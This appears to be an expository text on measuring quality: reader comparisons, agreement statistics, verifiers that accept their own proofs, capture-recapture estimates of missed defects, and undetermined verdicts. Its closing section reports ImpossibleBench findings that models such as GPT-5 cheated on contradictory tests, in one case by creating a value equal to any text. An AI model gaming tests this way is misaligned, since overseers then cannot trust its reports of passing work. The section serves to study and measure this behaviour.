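The most direct way to measure a change in friendliness is to show readers a note's draft and revision side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is friendlier. This works even if some readers are stricter than others, because each reader applies the same standard to both versions. The comparison can't show whether either version is friendly enough, so other readers have to judge one version without seeing the other.

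If readers compare 30 pairs and prefer the revision in 20, the coin-toss formula used for repairs and breakages gives a p-value of 0.10, so the result is not decisive. Readers also need the option to call a tie, because forcing them to choose between two equally friendly notes only adds noise.

Removing the labels doesn't always hide which version is which. METR acknowledges that the maintainers could have recognised patches that their projects had already merged. Readers of the tenants' notes might learn that the longer version is usually the revision. Asking them afterwards to guess which version was the revision is a useful check, although they may guess correctly just because the revision is better.

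Two readers should judge at least some of the same notes, and their raw agreement can flatter them. Say two readers each call 80 of 100 notes friendly, and they give the same verdict on 74. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). **Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

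Kappa here is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By comparison, the two researchers who sorted false claims in the coding-session study had an average kappa of 0.757.

A low kappa can mean that the question is vague, in which case examples of friendly and cold notes may help. It can also mean that people differ in what they find friendly. Training the readers until they agree would then hide disagreement the manager needs to know about. It seems better to recruit readers who resemble the tenants and report what share of them found each version friendly.

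Results also depend on whether reviewers are asked for a yes-or-no decision or a rating. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mostly over finishing touches. Such disagreements don't explain the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments, because the models still scored roughly half as well as they did on the tests when METR counted any patch above the 80% mark as a success.

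### When a system accepts its own proofs

Experts can check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, but this takes so long that it is tempting to rely on a system's own verdict instead. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia, a research agent Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, runs a self-critique loop that generates solutions until its verifier marks the problem as solved or it reaches a limit on model calls.

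Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Human experts then examined the solutions its verifier had accepted:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions the system's verifier accepted | 212 |
| Solutions on which experts reached a clear verdict | 200 |
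| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The verifier accepted solutions to 30% of the problems, but the experts concluded that the system had answered under 2%. They found flaws in 137 of the 200 solutions (68.5%).

Even a verifier with a low false acceptance rate can accept more wrong answers than right ones when few answers are right, as with open problems. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs of very hard problems and 20 are right. A verifier that accepts all 20 and only 5% of the wrong ones also accepts 49 wrong proofs, so 71% of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

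Fifty of the other losses were solutions that were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. A computer-checked proof would settle whether the reasoning is valid, but someone would still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, likewise warns that AI screening, expert review and computer checking support different claims.

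No literature search can prove that a solution is new, because an earlier one may have been missed. For eight of the 13 problems, the solution already existed in the literature. A later version of the paper reclassified the answer to problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, which reduced the number of new solutions to five. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), the paper that presents Aletheia, counts four open questions as resolved. Each further search can lower such a count, which is presumably why Feng and colleagues call their five solutions "seemingly novel".

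A system's own acceptance is sometimes a better guide than this. *QED* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model writing a proof separate from the model checking it. With GPT-5.5, the system's verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs of problems set by experts, and the experts accepted all 17. If the 17 are treated as independent, the true share of wrong proofs among those accepted could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. The contrast between the two systems shows why a verifier's record on one set of problems can't be applied to another, but it doesn't show that separating the roles made the difference, because the systems worked on different problems with different models.

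### Estimating the defects nobody found

A reviewer who finds 12 defects in a manual can't tell how many remain. Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number from the overlap between their lists. Suppose the second reviewer finds 10 defects, six of which are also on the first reviewer's list. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defects, there are about 20 in total. Together the two have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain.

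Biologists call this **capture–recapture**, because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. With N_A and N_B for the numbers found by each reviewer and N_AB for the number found by both, the estimated total is

N = N_A × N_B/N_AB.

The four unfound defects are much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, worked out the whole range of plausible answers, assuming that the reviewers look for every defect and that all defects are equally easy to find. The average number missed is then approximately

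(N_A − N_AB + 1)(N_B − N_AB + 1)/N_AB,

which is 7 × 5/6, or 5.8, for these reviewers. It is higher than four because a large number of missed defects is unlikely but possible, and that pulls the average up. Their formula for the standard deviation gives about 5.3. The manual could plausibly have no further defects or more than ten, so a fall in the estimate from four to two after a revision would mean nothing.

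The assumption that all defects are equally easy to find causes a worse problem. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy defects in a manual and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds ten defects, and 8.2 defects are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 12.2, which implies that hardly any remain, but about eight do, nearly all of them hard. If both reviewers lack the fact sheet, they will miss every defect that only the fact sheet could reveal, and the formula's estimate will leave those out.

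Software engineers have used capture-recapture on inspections since 1992, and their experience supports this. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) had software professionals at NASA inspect requirements documents with known defects, such as a 17-page cash machine specification that contained 29. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, which they reduced with a correction based on experience.

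For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds to the D defects found a share of the number f₁ that only one of the k inspectors found:

N = D + f₁ × (k − 1)/k.

If four inspectors find 18 defects and eight of those are on only one inspector's list, the estimated total, including defects no one found, is 18 + 8 × 3/4, or 24. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended this estimator.

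Models can do four reviews inexpensively, but four copies of one model probably miss many of the same defects, and judges from different companies make many of the same errors too. Their lists would overlap heavily, making the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if reviewers divide the manual between them, because their lists will have little overlap. False alarms also raise it by lengthening the lists without adding to the overlap, so someone has to confirm each defect before counting it. All the reviewers also need to read the same saved version.

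Planting defects, which is also a way to test critics, gives another estimate of the number of real defects. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted defects and 12 real ones, the estimated real total is 12/0.8, or 15. Briand and colleagues credit this idea to Mills but also cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewer had found only half of the real defects, there would be 24.

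Given these biases, an estimate of unfound defects is best read as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to review the work again. When the two reviewers are similar, a low estimate is poor evidence that the work is free of defects.

### A third verdict

A judge who has to answer yes or no will guess when the evidence is missing. Allowing a third verdict, **cannot be determined**, keeps those guesses out of the count. The judge should have to name the missing evidence, or the verdict becomes an easy way to avoid difficult items.

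The result is then a range. Suppose a set has 200 requirements:

| | Met | Cannot be determined | Unmet | Possible number met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 150 | 20 | 30 | 150 to 170 |
| Revision | 156 | 16 | 28 | 156 to 172 |

The change in the number of items met could be anything from a loss of 14 (156 − 170) to a gain of 22 (172 − 150), so improvement is not established, even though the revision looks better in every column. Leaving out the undetermined items would hide this uncertainty, because the share met would appear to rise from 150 of 180 (83.3%) to 156 of 184 (84.8%).

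Item-by-item records can narrow the range of possible gains. Suppose the 16 undetermined items in the revision were also undetermined in the draft, and the reviser didn't touch the text they depend on. Each of those 16 items then has the same status in both versions and can't affect the change. Among the other 184 items, the draft met between 150 and 154 and the revision met 156. The gain is therefore between two and six, which establishes improvement, at least for this set of work.

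A reviser can also create undetermined items. Replacing a false claim about the cause of the works with something too vague to verify may turn an unmet item into an undetermined one, whereas replacing the wrong hours with "during the day" still clearly breaks the requirement. The audit should therefore count moves into and out of the undetermined verdict, just as it counts repairs and new faults.

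The experts who graded Aletheia's solutions needed a third verdict for 12 of the 212. Depending on how those 12 are counted, 13 to 25 of the accepted solutions (6% to 12%) answered the intended question. That range is narrow enough to leave the conclusion unchanged.

### Requirements that no version can meet

When requirements conflict, the useful measure is whether the model reports the conflict. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks for this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In some tasks, they changed one expected answer so that it contradicted the written description, and in others, they added a second test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the original correct fix now failed.

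The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and told models not to edit the tests. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the rules, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 54% of SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. It passed 76% when a single expected answer was wrong, perhaps partly because that conflict is easier to miss. In one case, GPT-5 made two incompatible tests pass by creating a value that counted as equal to any text. On the smaller LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%.

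The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results on LiveCodeBench. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks under a loose prompt, but only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same instruction, o3 passed 33%.

Letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed made the problem slightly worse. It raised the average pass rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and on ordinary ones from 80% to 83%. A model gets no credit for explaining that the tests are wrong if the loop keeps returning "failed".

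Zhong and colleagues then let models end the run at once by submitting a set phrase that asked for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The main prompt had already told models to stop if they found a flawed test, so the new option probably helped because stopping now ended the loop. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

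A model can have a low cheating rate without reporting the conflict, for example if it submits ten failing programs and never mentions the problem. A fuller test would record the share of impossible tasks on which the model correctly names the conflict, and the share of ordinary tasks on which it wrongly reports one. The manager could write 20 requests in which the safety notice is longer than the word limit and 20 matching requests in which it fits. A model that reports a conflict in 18 of the first group and one of the second is useful, but one that reports 18 in each group doesn't help the manager tell which requests are impossible.
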